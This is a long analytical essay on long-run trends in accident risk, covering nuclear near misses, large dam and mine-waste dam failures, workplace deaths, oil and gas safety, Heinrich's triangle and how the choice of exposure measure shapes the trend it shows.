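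The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 74 precursors, or near misses, from 2015 to 2024, the lowest total for any ten years since the programme began. Near misses have therefore become rarer over the long run, but there was no significant trend within that decade. Event reports from plants fell from 352 in 2016 to 165 in 2024, while precursors hardly changed, from 11 to 10, so counting reports alone would have overstated the improvement.

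The lack of a trend doesn't prove that progress has stopped, because with only 74 events, a real decline of 7% a year would fail to reach statistical significance more than half the time. More recent indicators are reassuring but coarse. In fiscal year 2025, no event at an American nuclear power plant met the NRC's criteria for an "abnormal occurrence", and 90 of 95 reactors were in the agency's top performance category, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*.

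The number of precursors is also an imperfect measure of danger. Two of the 74, both losses of outside power, account for about 65% of the total calculated risk, so the risk from near misses is heavy-tailed, much like accident costs. The analysts found no significant trend in the total risk either.

Precursors involving failures of emergency diesel generators have become more common. There were 16 from 2022 to 2024, matching the three-year record set in 1990–1992. The increase isn't statistically significant over the decade. But a plant relies on these generators when it loses outside power, and the risk models may understate the danger if they miss a cause that could disable several at once.

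## Large dams: failure rates across two centuries of construction

Engineers have built tens of thousands of large dams since the 19th century, and hundreds have failed, so the decline in dam failures is much easier to measure than any decline in core melts. A large dam's chance of failing in a given year has dropped more than tenfold since the early 20th century. But dams completed after 2000 seem to have failed more often in their first years than dams completed in the previous 25 years did in theirs.

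The main source is the International Commission on Large Dams (ICOLD), a professional association that has published lists of failures since the 1970s. Its *Statistical analysis of dam failures* (ICOLD, 2019) lists 322 failures up to May 2018. A dam counts as large if it is more than 15 metres high, measured from its foundation, or more than 5 metres high if it holds over 3 million cubic metres of water. A failure is an uncontrolled release of the stored water, or a total loss of integrity of the dam, its foundation or the ground at its sides.

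Under this definition, ICOLD counts the Lower San Fernando dam in California, which slid during an earthquake in 1971 without releasing its water. It also counts Vajont in Italy, where a landslide into the reservoir in 1963 sent a wave over the dam and killed about 2,000 people, although the dam is still standing. It excludes accidents confined to spillways or gates and failures of dams that hold mine waste.

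By ICOLD's count, 0.19% of Asia's large dams have failed, compared with 0.79% in Europe and 1.17% in North America. ICOLD attributes such differences to uneven reporting, and leaves 23,841 Asian dams and 11 failures out of its statistics. It doesn't say which country these dams are in, but its list of failures includes exactly 11 in China, among them Banqiao in 1975, probably the deadliest dam failure in history. The rates below therefore seem to cover only dams outside China.

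### Failures by date of construction and by dam-year

The first four columns of this table come from ICOLD. The last is calculated from its figures for the share of failures that happened during construction or in the first five years.

| Built | Dams | Failed by 2018 | Share failed | Share failed within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1901 | 1,588 | 67 | 4.22% | 1.3% |
| 1901–1925 | 2,220 | 73 | 3.29% | 1.7% |
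| 1926–1950 | 3,567 | 41 | 1.15% | 0.5% |
| 1951–1975 | 12,349 | 73 | 0.59% | 0.35% |
| 1976–2000 | 11,105 | 32 | 0.29% | 0.17% |
| After 2000 | 2,641 | 10 | 0.38% | 0.38% |

The share of dams from each period that have failed exaggerates the progress, because a dam built in 1910 has had a century to fail and one built in 1990 less than thirty years. Counting failures per dam-year avoids this problem. ICOLD counts 1,588 dams in 1900 and 3,808 in 1925, an average of about 2,700, or roughly 67,000 dam-years over the 25 years. In that period 54 dams failed, a rate of 8 per 10,000 dam-years.

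| Period | Failures | Dam-years | Failures per 10,000 dam-years | Average change per year since the period before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1901–1925 | 54 | 67,000 | 8.0 | – |
| 1926–1950 | 41 | 140,000 | 2.9 | −3.9% |
| 1951–1975 | 77 | 339,000 | 2.3 | −1.0% |
| 1976–2000 | 63 | 632,000 | 1.0 | −3.2% |
| 2001–2018 | 40 | 579,000 | 0.7 | −1.7% |

Over the whole period the failure rate of large dams fell by 2.5% a year, which halves it every 27 years. That is much slower than in aviation or on the railways. The last step is uncertain, since the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 3.5% a year to no change.

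### How dams fail

Most large dams are embankments of earth or rock. Of the 232 embankment failures that ICOLD could classify by date of construction, 101 were due to overtopping, 80 to internal erosion and 46 to structural failure, such as a slope sliding away.

In overtopping, the reservoir rises above the crest and water runs down the far side of the dam, eroding it. According to Scientific American's *Dams Worldwide Are at Risk of Catastrophic Failure*, this can destroy an embankment in less than an hour. Dams have spillways to carry floods past them, but a spillway can be too small, or its gates can jam. At Tous in Spain, operators couldn't open the gates during a flood in 1982, and the dam broke. Among the failures for which ICOLD gives the size of the flood, 59 happened in floods smaller than the one the dam was designed for and 33 in larger ones. Smaller floods are more common, and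 many old dams have spillways that don't meet modern standards.

Internal erosion starts with seepage. All embankments leak a little, and good ones contain layers of sand or gravel that let the water out while holding back the soil. If those layers are missing or badly made, the water carries soil grains away and leaves a small channel. More water flows through the channel and widens it, until the dam collapses. Unlike overtopping, this usually happens in normal weather. In 1976 it destroyed the 93-metre Teton dam in Idaho while the reservoir was filling for the first time.

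Concrete and masonry dams resist erosion much better, but they depend on the rock beneath and beside them. Of their 59 failures, 25 began in the foundation. An arch dam is especially vulnerable because its curve transfers the force of the water to the sides of the valley. At Malpasset in France, the rock on one side gave way in 1959, five years after the dam was built, and the flood killed more than 400 people.

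### Why the first years are the most dangerous

About half of the failures in ICOLD's list happened in the dam's first ten years, and half of those in the first two. The main reason is that engineers can't test a dam at full load before they fill the reservoir. For water of depth h, the horizontal force on each metre of the dam's length is

F = ½ρgh²

where ρ is the density of water and g the acceleration due to gravity. At a depth of 50 metres the force equals the weight of about 1,250 tonnes on every metre of dam. At half that depth it is only a quarter as large, so a half-full reservoir is a weak test of whether the dam will hold when full.

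The first filling also sends water through cracks in the rock. A dam with a serious hidden defect is likely to fail then, so the dams that survive are sounder on average than all those built. The hazard rate of the group can therefore fall with age even if no individual dam gets stronger. Opyrchał (2026), in *Hazard function, reliability function and mean time to failure of dams*, models the hazard rate of dams built up to 1986 as a power function of age in the early period and as a constant after that.

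### Dams built after 2000

All ten failures of dams built after 2000 came within five years of construction. Many failures of dams built in 1976–2000 came later, so comparing all failures from the two periods would be misleading. In their first five years, about 19 of the 11,105 dams built in 1976–2000 failed, compared with 10 of the 2,641 built since, a share 2.2 times as high.

To see whether chance could explain this, suppose the early risk was the same in both groups. The newer dams are 19.2% of the total, so each of the 29 early failures had a 19.2% chance of being one of them, and the expected number is 5.6. The probability of ten or more is

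P(X ≥ 10) = Σ C(29, k) × 0.192^k × 0.808^(29−k), summed from k = 10 to 29,

which is about 4%. This is a one-sided probability, and anyone who would have been just as interested in a fall should double it. On the other hand, some of the newer dams had been standing for less than five years when the list closed, so the comparison slightly understates their risk.

Another explanation, ICOLD suggests, is that the internet has made failures easier to find. The older lists were certainly incomplete, since the 2019 survey added 65 failures from before 1993, a quarter of all those now known from that time. More than half of the early failures among dams from 1976–2000 would have to be missing to explain the whole difference, which seems a lot. But if only four were missing, the probability would rise from 4% to 9%.

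The ten dams were in Brazil, India, Iraq, Laos, Pakistan and Vietnam, whereas the early failures among dams from 1976–2000 also include some in France, New Zealand, Spain and the United States. This doesn't settle the matter either, because failures would be concentrated in poorer countries whether dams there had become less safe or reporting had improved mainly there.

Height is a better clue, because a small dam's failure is more likely to have gone unnoticed in the past. ICOLD puts three of the ten in its lowest class, under 15 metres. If we exclude dams of that height from both groups of failures and assume they made up similar shares of the older and newer dams built, the newer dams' risk is only about 1.7 times that of the older ones, and the probability rises above 10%.

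The number of new dams is uncertain too. ICOLD's register relies on inventories submitted by member countries, according to UNDRR's *Dam Failure*, and a review commissioned by the World Bank in 2023 found at least 15 global datasets with different numbers of dams. If countries are slow to register new dams, the calculated failure share for the newest group is too high.

A more thorough study, published in Nature Water in March 2025 by researchers from the Dutch institutes Deltares and IHE Delft and from Imperial College London, also finds a rise. It uses survival analysis, which estimates how a dam's yearly chance of failing depends on its age and other characteristics, and takes into account that most dams have not failed yet. According to the magazine Down To Earth, the study found a high risk of failure early in a dam's life and rising failure rates among new dams in low-income regions,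 especially in monsoon climates. A more detailed summary, Wodne Sprawy's *New dams pose increased risk of failure. Scientists call for investment*, reports that failures had previously fallen by about 30% per decade. ICOLD's figures imply almost the same pace, 28%, between 1951–1975 and 1976–2000.

The survival analysis supports the idea that new dams have become riskier, but it is not independent evidence, because it also uses ICOLD's data. It can separate the effect of a dam's age from the effects of its height and location, but it can't account for unrecorded failures.

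The study attributes the rise partly to heavier floods, but the individual cases give this only limited support. Seven of the ten dams failed during floods. ICOLD records only one of these floods as larger than the dam was designed for and four as smaller, and doesn't give the size of the other two. It also lists geotechnical problems (problems with the soil or rock) as the cause of seven of the ten failures. Faulty design and construction therefore seem at least as important as the weather, although some of the dams may have been designed for floods that were too small.

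The rise is plausible but unproven. The end of the earlier improvement is clearer. The share of dams failing within five years halved from 1951–1975 to 1976–2000. If it had halved again, only about two of the newer dams would have failed.

### Ageing and the Derna disaster

More than half of the world's large dams are over 50 years old. *Ageing Water Storage Infrastructure* (2021), a report from the United Nations University's UNU-INWEH, sets an "alert" threshold at that age. As dams age, concrete and steel deteriorate and gates wear out. A co-author of the report told PreventionWeb that he had found reports of more than 170 dam failures between 2015 and 2019, and that reported failures had risen steeply since 2005. ICOLD lists an average of only about two large-dam failures a year since 2000, so his count probably includes many small dams. Counts of small-dam failures are the most sensitive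 to changes in reporting.

The survival analysis found much weaker signs of ageing than of early failure. According to Wodne Sprawy, the risk of failure is stable after the first five years and rises only after about fifty. ICOLD's counts of embankment failures by age show a similar pattern when divided by a rough estimate of how many dams have reached each age.

| Age of embankment dam | Failures | Approximate failures per 10,000 dam-years |
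|---|---|---|
| 0–9 years | 112 | 5 |
| 10–29 years | 59 | 1.5 |
| 30–49 years | 18 | 0.7 |
| 50–89 years | 30 | 1.5 |

The increase after 50 years may be due to wear, or the older dams may have been less safe from the start. Every dam that had reached the age of 70 by 2018 was built before 1950, when engineers knew less about soils and floods. The available counts are too small to separate the two effects reliably.

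Old dams can also become less safe without deteriorating, if floods get bigger or turn out to have been underestimated. Since 2000, 70% of the failures in ICOLD's list have happened during floods. In 2019 heavy rain damaged the spillway of the Toddbrook dam in England, and the authorities evacuated people living below it. Aberystwyth University's *Dam disasters of the 1920s made reservoirs safer* (2025) describes how a helicopter dropped 400 tonnes of stone on the damaged section while fire crews pumped out water. The commander on site said that water was flowing in five times as fast as they could remove it, but the dam held.

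Two dams above the Libyan city of Derna, both built in the 1970s, broke in September 2023 when a storm brought 414 millimetres of rain in 24 hours to the surrounding region. Wodne Sprawy gives a death toll of nearly 6,000, though estimates vary widely. Overtopping probably caused the failures, but an engineer quoted by Scientific American cautioned that only a full investigation could confirm this. ICOLD's list ends five years before the Derna failures, so it does not include them.

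The survival analysis predicts 23 failures among existing dams between 2023 and 2035, or 1.8 a year. Dams built before 2001 failed at about 1.7 a year between 2001 and 2018, so the forecast implies no further fall in the yearly number. The study also estimates that 4.4% of large dams have a yearly chance of failure above 1 in 10,000, the target in design guidelines for dams whose failure would do great harm.

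### A failure rate that hardly changed

Rana, Ghahramani and colleagues (2022) seem to reach the opposite conclusion from ICOLD. They estimate that between 394 and 608 large water dams failed from 1965 to 2020, more than ICOLD lists for all of history. Their count is higher mainly because they estimate the missing Chinese failures instead of leaving China out. In their analysis, the cumulative failure rate (all failures since 1965 divided by all dams built since 1965) stayed fairly constant and was 1.2% to 1.8% in 2020. Excluding China, it was about 0.7%.

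Part of the disagreement arises because a cumulative failure rate responds slowly to improvement, especially when few new dams are being built. Construction has fallen by more than 90% since its peak in the 1970s. Suppose 80% of the dams were built before 1990 with a 1.5% chance of failing, and engineers then halved that chance for the rest. The cumulative rate would fall only from 1.5% to 1.35%, which is well within the uncertainty of the estimate.

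But the study's result also exposes a weakness in the failure rate per dam-year as a measure of safety. If dams fail mostly when they are new, that rate will fall whenever countries build fewer of them, even if each new dam is as dangerous as before. Dams in their first five years made up about 18% of all dam-years in 1951–1975 and only 2% in 2001–2018. If new and older dams had each kept their 1951–1975 failure rates, this change alone would have cut the overall rate from 2.3 to about 1.4 failures per 10,000 dam-years. The actual rate in 2001–2018 was 0.7, so more than half of the fall came from the fleet getting older and the rest from dams getting safer.

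Deaths per dam have also declined. Failures killed about 40,100 people from 1965 to 2020, according to the University of Waterloo's *Historical frequency and impact of dam failures*, a summary of the same research. Based on the death toll given above, Derna added about 15% to that total in one night.

### Mine-waste dams

Mines grind rock into fine sand to extract the metal, and store the wet waste, called tailings, behind dams. Rana and colleagues count 303 reported failures of these dams between 1965 and 2020. The number of failures per year stayed roughly constant while the number of new dams built each year grew to three to four times its earlier level, so the share that failed went down. Nobody knows how many tailings dams exist, so the size of the decline is unclear. About 4.4% have failed if there are 6,810, the lowest estimate, and about 1.5% if there are 20,230, the highest. Rana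 and colleagues think the true figure is closer to 1.5%, about the same as for water dams.

The harm from each failure, however, has increased. The average volume of waste released has grown roughly in line with the amount mines produce, and environmental damage has risen, especially since 2014. Failures that release at least a million cubic metres now happen about every 18 months. Each failure kills about six people on average, far fewer than a water dam failure.

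The Fundão dam at Mariana in Brazil collapsed in 2015 and killed 20 people, according to The Chemical Engineer's *The Forgotten and the Dammed*. A risk expert then warned that all 144 of the country's large tailings dams were at significant risk. In 2019 the dam at Brumadinho, in the same state, collapsed and killed about 270.

Tailings dams may be harder to make safe than water dams because mines often keep raising them for decades as waste accumulates. Each time, the dam has to hold a larger load than it has held before. A water dam normally reaches its full height before the reservoir fills, and its most dangerous period is over within a few years.

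## Deaths at work in general: a long fall and a recent plateau

In 1900, accidents at work killed 26 of every 100,000 British workers. In the year to March 2026 the rate was 0.37 per 100,000, about one seventieth as high. The early rate comes from Roberts and colleagues' study of dangerous occupations, and the latest from *Work-related fatal injuries in Great Britain, 2026* (2026), the annual report of Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). The last column below is calculated from these two sources.

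| Period | Deaths per 100,000 British workers a year | Average fall per year since the period before |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 26 | – |
| 1920s | 16 | 2.0% |
| Late 1940s | 8.4 | 2.8% |
| 1970s | 3.0 | 3.7% |
| 2010–2019 | 0.5 | 4.4% |
| 2025/26 | 0.37 | 2–4% |

The rate halved about every 20 years over the whole period, and the decline was speeding up until recently. The last figure is a range because Roberts and colleagues round the 2010s rate to one digit.

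HSE's *Work-related fatal injuries in Great Britain, 2025* (2025) called the fatal injury rate "broadly flat" over the last decade or so, which would mean the clear decline ended around 2014. A year later, after updating its model, HSE said only that the decline had slowed. The numbers of deaths support the later, more cautious wording. Deaths fell from 495 in 1981 to 217 in 2005/06, or 3.4% a year. Average annual deaths fell from 142 in 2016/17–2018/19 to 131 in the three years to March 2026, or a little over 1% a year. The 95% interval for that second change runs from a fall of 3% a year to a rise of 1%, so the decline has probably slowed but may not have stopped.

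The American plateau is clearer. According to Financial Advisor's *More older Americans are on the job and dying there too*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated 61 deaths per 100,000 workers in 1913 and 3.5 in 2018, but the number of deaths rose in six of the nine years to 2018. That suggests the clear decline ended around 2009. The Bureau's *Fatal work injuries down in 2024* (2026) reports a rate between 3.3 and 3.7 in every year from 2015 to 2024. There are about 5,000 deaths a year, so chance changes the rate by only one or two per cent. It therefore can't explain this plateau, though it might explain one in aviation, where deaths are fewer.

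The rate for 2024, the latest year published, was 3.3, the lowest of the ten. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *National Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries in 2024* (2026) shows that nearly half of the drop in deaths since 2023 came from fewer drug and alcohol overdoses. The census counts overdoses, homicides and suicides at work, which together made up more than a fifth of the deaths in 2024.

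Loomis, Richardson and colleagues (2004), in *Deindustrialisation and the long term decline in fatal occupational injuries*, used death certificates to count accidental deaths in the private sector, leaving out overdoses, homicides and suicides. The rate fell from 5.48 per 100,000 in 1980 to 2.99 in 1996, or 3.7% a year. With the same exclusions, the 2024 census rate is about 2.6, which would mean a fall of only 0.5% a year since 1996. The true decline was probably faster, because the census draws on many more records than death certificates and so misses fewer deaths.

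The British and American figures aren't directly comparable, because the British figures exclude deaths on public roads, while roadway incidents account for 23% of the American total. Both also exclude most deaths from disease. HSE estimates that past exposure to dust and chemicals at work causes about 13,000 deaths a year from cancer and lung disease in Britain, roughly 100 times the number of fatal accidents.

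### Safer jobs, or fewer people in dangerous ones

The overall death rate at work can fall without any job becoming safer, if workers move from dangerous industries to safer ones. Death rates differ enough between industries for this to matter. HSE (2026) reports a death rate of 8.09 per 100,000 in British agriculture, forestry and fishing, 22 times the average for all industries.

To separate the two effects, statisticians recalculate the later rate as if the mix of industries had never changed. If wᵢ is the share of workers in industry i in the first year, and Rᵢ is that industry's death rate in the last year, the fixed-mix rate is

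R_fixed = Σ wᵢRᵢ

Suppose a country has only factories and offices. Over several decades both become half as dangerous, and half the factory workers move to offices.

| | Share of workers in factories | Deaths per 100,000 in factories | Deaths per 100,000 in offices | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 50% | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Last year | 25% | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Last year's death rates with the first year's mix | 50% | 5 | 1 | 3 |

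The overall rate fell by two thirds. If the mix of jobs had stayed the same, it would have fallen by only half. Jobs becoming safer therefore halved the rate, and workers moving into less dangerous jobs cut the remainder by a third.

How much of the four-point fall is credited to each cause depends on the order of the steps. If the jobs are made safer first, safer jobs account for three points and the movement of workers for one. Moving the workers first takes the rate from 6 to 4, and making the jobs safer then takes it from 4 to 2, so each cause gets two points.

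Loomis and colleagues did this calculation for 45 American industries. If the mix of industries had stayed as it was in 1980, the 1996 death rate would have been 3.41 instead of 2.99. Safer jobs within industries multiplied the rate by 0.62, and the shift of employment between industries multiplied it by 0.88. Loomis and colleagues attribute 10–15% of the improvement to that shift, though the gap between 3.41 and 2.99 is 17% of the total fall. By either figure, most of the decline happened within industries. Manufacturing's share of employment shrank by 30%, but construction is also dangerous, and its share grew.

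The method doesn't account for changes inside an industry. If a factory automates its most dangerous task or sends it abroad, the calculation treats the whole industry as safer. Shrinking industries also improved more slowly, by 2.7% a year compared with 3.4% for the others. Richardson and Loomis (1997), in *Trends in fatal occupational injuries and industrial restructuring in North Carolina*, found that the state's overall death rate fell in the 1980s while the rate in its shrinking manufacturing industries rose by 9.6% a year.

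Britain's longer decline must be partly due to the end of coal mining. Deaths in coal mines between 1900 and 2019 equalled 27% of those in the general workforce. But even if a third of the deaths in 1900 had been in industries that later disappeared, excluding them would lower the starting rate only from 26 to about 17, and the rate would still have fallen by 98%.

An ageing workforce can also hide progress in safety. British workers aged 65 and over die at work at four times the average rate. If their share of the workforce rose by two percentage points, the overall rate would rise by about 6% without any job becoming more dangerous. In the United States, workplace deaths in this age group rose from 676 in 2020 to 824 in 2024, so ageing may account for part of the American plateau.

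### Oil and gas production

Oil and gas producers face ordinary workplace dangers as well as the risk of large fires and explosions. Their trade association, IOGP, has collected accident data from its members since 1985. According to IOGP's *Safety performance indicators* (2026), companies take part voluntarily, and the figures cover their employees and contractors worldwide, onshore and offshore.

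IOGP measures deaths per 100 million hours worked, so a rate of 1 is about 2 deaths per 100,000 full-time workers a year. The rate fell by more than 90% between 1985 and 2024, according to JPT's *Report presents complex safety picture as fatalities rise but fatality rate dips* (2025). It fell by an average of at least 5.7% a year, faster than the rate for work in general. The recent figures, from JPT for 2019 and 2020 and from IOGP for later years, vary much more from year to year. A recordable injury is one that causes death, lost or restricted workdays, or medical treatment.

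| Year | Deaths per 100 million hours | Recordable injuries per death |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.82 | 110 |
| 2020 | 0.55 | 122 |
| 2021 | 0.75 | 101 |
| 2022 | 1.28 | 69 |
| 2023 | 0.82 | 103 |
| 2024 | 0.77 | 96 |
| 2025 | 1.35 | 53 |

In 2025, 52 people died, compared with 32 the year before, although members reported 7% fewer hours. The 2025 deaths happened in 40 accidents. Frost (2026), in *Monthly Reflections June 2026*, counts 35 that killed one person and five that killed 17 between them. The 32 deaths in 2024 happened in 21 accidents. If the underlying rate had been the same in both years, chance would produce so large a difference only about 1% of the time. But 2022 was about as bad as 2025, with 29 fatal accidents in a third fewer hours, so it is too early to call this a reversal.

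Offshore work isn't consistently more dangerous than onshore work. In 2023 the onshore death rate was higher (0.90 against 0.59), in 2024 the offshore rate was more than twice the onshore rate (1.31 against 0.56), and in 2025 they were almost equal. A single helicopter crash or explosion can determine which rate is higher in a given year.

### Heinrich's triangle

In 2025 the death rate rose by 75%, while the recordable injury rate fell from 0.81 to 0.75 per million hours. That conflicts with one of the oldest ideas in workplace safety. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), Herbert Heinrich, an engineer at an American insurance company, claimed that for every accident that causes a major injury, 29 cause minor injuries and 300 cause none. Later writers drew the numbers as a triangle with deaths at the top, and many safety managers concluded that reducing small accidents would reduce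 deaths in proportion.

The idea makes sense for some accidents. A dropped spanner may miss a worker, bruise his arm or kill him, depending on where he is standing, so fewer drops should mean fewer deaths. But the safety engineer Fred Manuele, one of Heinrich's best-known critics, pointed out that nobody has been able to find the files behind the original ratio, so modern data offer a better test.

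IOGP (2026) still publishes its figures as triangles, but the number of recordable injuries per death ranged from 53 to 122 between 2016 and 2025. Chance explains part of this variation, because only 14 people died in the year with the highest ratio. The causes of injuries and deaths are more informative, and the table shows selected causes for 2025.

| Cause | Injuries causing lost workdays | Deaths |
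|---|---|---|
| Slips and trips on the level | 195 | 0 |
| Overexertion or strain | 70 | 0 |
| Caught in, under or between objects | 154 | 9 |
| Struck by an object (not dropped) | 138 | 8 |
| Falls from height | 56 | 5 |
| Dropped objects | 29 | 8 |
| Drowning and other water accidents | 3 | 4 |

Slips and trips caused more lost-time injuries than anything else, but they killed nobody from 2021 to 2025. If the companies had prevented every slip, trip and strain in 2025, they would have had 29% fewer lost-time injuries but the same 52 deaths. The ratio of injuries to deaths may be stable for a single type of accident, but the overall ratio depends on the mix of types, much as an overall death rate depends on the mix of industries.

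### The record low in American mining

American mines seemed to provide another example in 2025. The US Department of Labor (2026) announced that the all-injury rate, which includes deaths, had fallen from 1.82 to 1.74 per 200,000 hours worked, an all-time low, though Bloomberg Law's *Mining Injury Rate Hit Low in 2025 During Coal Production Push* (2026) calls it a ten-year low. Deaths rose from 28 to 33 that year, according to North American Mining's *MSHA reported 33 fatalities in 2025* (2026).

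On its own, this is weak evidence against Heinrich. Even if the danger had been the same in both years, the two counts would differ by at least five about 60% of the time. The direction of the change also depends on which twelve months are counted. In the fiscal year, which ends in September, deaths fell from 31 to 28.

The longer record is a much better test. These five-year averages come from MSHA's fiscal-year figures for all American mines.

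| Fiscal years | All injuries per 200,000 hours | Deaths per 200,000 hours | Injuries per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991–1995 | 7.29 | 0.0289 | 252 |
| 2001–2005 | 4.31 | 0.0210 | 205 |
| 2011–2015 | 2.55 | 0.0126 | 202 |
| 2021–2025 | 1.85 | 0.0127 | 145 |

Over the first twenty years, injuries fell by 65% and deaths by 56%, much as Heinrich's followers would have expected. Injuries then fell by another 28%, while the death rate stayed the same. With 200 deaths in 2011–2015 and 172 in 2021–2025, the 95% interval for the change in the death rate runs from a fall of about 18% to a rise of about 24%, so it is very unlikely that the death rate fell by 28% as injuries did.

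The two rates had also diverged between 1984 and 1989, but in the opposite direction, when the all-injury rate rose from 5.7 to 9.1 and the death rate fell by 23%. As with incident reports in aviation, the injury rate may have risen only because mines reported more of their injuries.

### Judging disasters by smaller events

IOGP's members record about 3,000 injuries a year, enough to estimate the injury rate to within about 4%. But that rate mainly reflects accidents such as trips, so a company can't use it to judge its risk of an explosion, however much data it has.

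Data on small events are more useful if analysts choose the events that could have become disasters. Norway's petroleum safety regulator, Havtil, counts near misses that could have led to a major accident separately from personal injuries. Nuclear accident precursors are another example. In 2026, IOGP will ask its members for data on incidents that could have killed or permanently injured someone. Such counts can reveal a danger even in a year when few people happen to die. Fewer oil and gas workers died in accidents involving leaks, fires and loss of well control in 2025 than in 2024, but Frost notes that there were just as many of the most serious process safety events, and that they could easily have killed more people.

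However, a stricter selection leaves fewer events to compare. Norway's seven onshore petroleum plants had six near misses with major accident potential in 2024 and three in 2025. Even if the danger had not changed, nine such events would split at least that unevenly between the two years about half the time.

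## How the choice of exposure measure changes the trend

An accident rate can fall because accidents become rarer or because the exposure measure grows, as when trains run fuller or miners become more productive. For American coal, the improvement since 1900 looks 14 times as large under one common exposure measure as under another. Over one twenty-year period, the two measures even moved in opposite directions.

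### Deaths per miner and deaths per ton

In 1900, 3.3 of every 1,000 American coal miners died in accidents. In 2021–2025 the rate was 0.15 per 1,000 a year, 22 times lower. Deaths per ton of coal fell even more. The country produced about 270 million short tons in 1900 (a short ton is 907 kilograms), so there were 5.5 deaths per million tons. Based on MSHA's production figures for fiscal years 2021–2025, the rate was 0.018 deaths per million tons, about 300 times lower.

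The two rates differ by output per worker:

deaths per ton = deaths per miner / tons per miner

Deaths per miner fell 22-fold while annual output per miner rose 14-fold, from 600 to 8,600 tons, so deaths per ton fell about 300-fold. Much of the increase in output per miner came from machines and from surface mines, which produced 60% of American coal in 2024 according to the National Mining Association's *U.S. Coal Production Trends* (2025). At a steady pace, deaths per miner would have halved every 28 years and deaths per ton every 15.

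| Period | Deaths per 1,000 miners a year | Deaths per million tons | Tons per miner a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 3.3 | 5.5 | 600 |
| 1950 | 1.3 | 1.15 | 1,200 |
| 1970 | 1.8 | 0.42 | 4,300 |
| 1984–1988 | 0.42 | 0.090 | 4,600 |
| 2011–2015 | 0.14 | 0.018 | 7,900 |
| 2021–2025 | 0.15 | 0.018 | 8,600 |

The per-ton figures for 1950 and 1970 come from Laird, in *Risk Assessment and Occupational Health*. Between those years, deaths per ton fell by 63% while deaths per miner rose by 36%. Mines had replaced hundreds of thousands of workers with machines, and the miners who kept their jobs were in more danger than before. The size of the rise depends on the end year, because 1970 was a bad one. From 1950 to 1969, deaths per miner rose by only 14% in MSHA's table.

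People have argued about these two measures for a century. In a 1927 labour magazine article, *Reuben Williams and His Brothers*, Silverman accused statisticians of using deaths per ton to "cover up the wholesale slaughter in American mines". Laird quotes the risk analysts Crouch and Wilson, who considered deaths per ton the better measure for a nation that needs a certain amount of coal, but thought deaths per miner might matter more to a labour leader. Laird objects that this treats the national total as the public interest and the miners' own risk as a special interest.

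Crouch and Wilson have a point, since 383 fewer miners died in 1970 than in 1950 even though the country mined more coal. But deaths per ton can't show whether mining became a safer job, which it did not between 1950 and 1970. The choice of measure also affects judgements about laws. Henderson, for example, used deaths per ton to judge the 1969 safety act.

### Flights, hours and kilometres

In aviation, risk is usually measured per flight, per passenger boarding or per passenger-kilometre. Voronoi's *Accident Rate by Aircraft Type* quotes Boeing as saying that it divides accidents by departures because they correlate more strongly with departures than with flight-hours. In Boeing's figures for 2016–2025, landing takes up 1% of a typical 1.5-hour flight but accounts for 35% of fatal accidents, while cruise takes up 57% of the flight and accounts for 10%.

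A long flight has more cruising but still only one takeoff and one landing, so its risk per hour or per kilometre is low. Boeing's numbers allow a rough estimate. The average jet flight in 2025 lasted 2.4 hours, of which about 1.7 hours would be cruising if the other phases take as long as on the 1.5-hour flight. If 10% of the average flight's risk comes from cruising and grows in proportion to cruising time, while the other 90% is the same for every flight, then a ten-hour flight is about 1.5 times as likely to end in a fatal accident as a 1.5-hour flight. Its risk per hour, however, is less than a quarter as high.

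The 10% is uncertain because only three of the 31 fatal accidents in Boeing's figures happened during cruise. Cruise's share of deaths on board was 6% in 2016–2025, but 27% in an earlier edition of the figures summarised by the Flight Safety Foundation. At 6%, the long flight is about 1.3 times as dangerous as the short one but looks about five times as safe per hour. At 27%, it is about 2.5 times as dangerous but still looks more than twice as safe per hour.

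The same effect makes the safety trend look better when flights get longer. From 1959 to 2014, Western-built jets flew 1.26 billion hours on 686 million flights, an average of 1.8 hours per flight. The average for 2025 is 29% longer. If all the risk came from takeoff and landing, and the risk per flight never changed, the accident rate per flight-hour would still have fallen by 22%.

Risk per passenger-kilometre has the same weakness. In Barnett's series, risk per boarding has fallen 39-fold since 1968–1977. If the average trip had become 50% longer over that time, risk per passenger-kilometre would have fallen 59-fold, with the extra gain due only to longer trips.

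Risk per boarding can also fall without any airline becoming safer. Airlines that carry more passengers count for more in this measure, so it falls when traffic grows fastest on airlines that were already safe. This is one reason Barnett's risk per flight could fall so much less than his risk per boarding.

### Trains and their passengers

On railways, the number of people on each train links the two measures:

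deaths per passenger-km = (accidents per train-km × passenger deaths per accident) / passengers per train

Fatal accidents per train-kilometre fall by a factor of 6.8 over 25 years at Evans's rate of decline for Britain, 7.4% a year. If the average train carries 1.6 times as many passengers by the end of that time, and each accident kills as many people as before, deaths per passenger-kilometre fall by a factor of 11. An increase of that size is plausible for Britain, where passenger travel more than doubled between the mid-1990s and 2019 while train mileage grew much less.

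That last assumption is doubtful, because an accident on a fuller train can kill more people. If deaths per accident rose in proportion to passengers per train, the two rates would fall equally fast. Evans's record shows no significant trend in deaths per accident, but the record is too small to rule one out.

Passenger-kilometres are a suitable exposure measure for the risk to rail passengers, but not for the risk to people hit at level crossings or on the tracks, who account for most railway deaths. Their risk depends on how many trains pass, not on how full the trains are.

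### Reactor-years and terawatt-hours

Core melts per reactor-year measure how likely a plant is to have a severe accident. Deaths per terawatt-hour (a billion kilowatt-hours) measure how many people die in producing a given amount of electricity, so they are the right measure for comparing nuclear power with coal or gas. Converting one into the other requires two more numbers, the deaths per accident and the electricity each reactor produces in a year.

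The estimate of one core melt per 5,000 reactor-years counts four accidents. The average reactor generates about 6 terawatt-hours a year, so this is one melt per 30,000 terawatt-hours. If a melt kills 1,000 people on average, including later cancer deaths, core melts would cause about 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour. A common estimate for coal is about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, nearly all from air pollution.

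The number of deaths per melt is the least certain figure. Three Mile Island probably killed nobody, while estimates for Chernobyl range from a few dozen deaths to tens of thousands. But even at 10,000 deaths per melt, nuclear power would cause 0.3 deaths per terawatt-hour, far fewer than coal. So someone can consistently believe both that nuclear power is among the safest ways to make electricity and that core melts are much too frequent.

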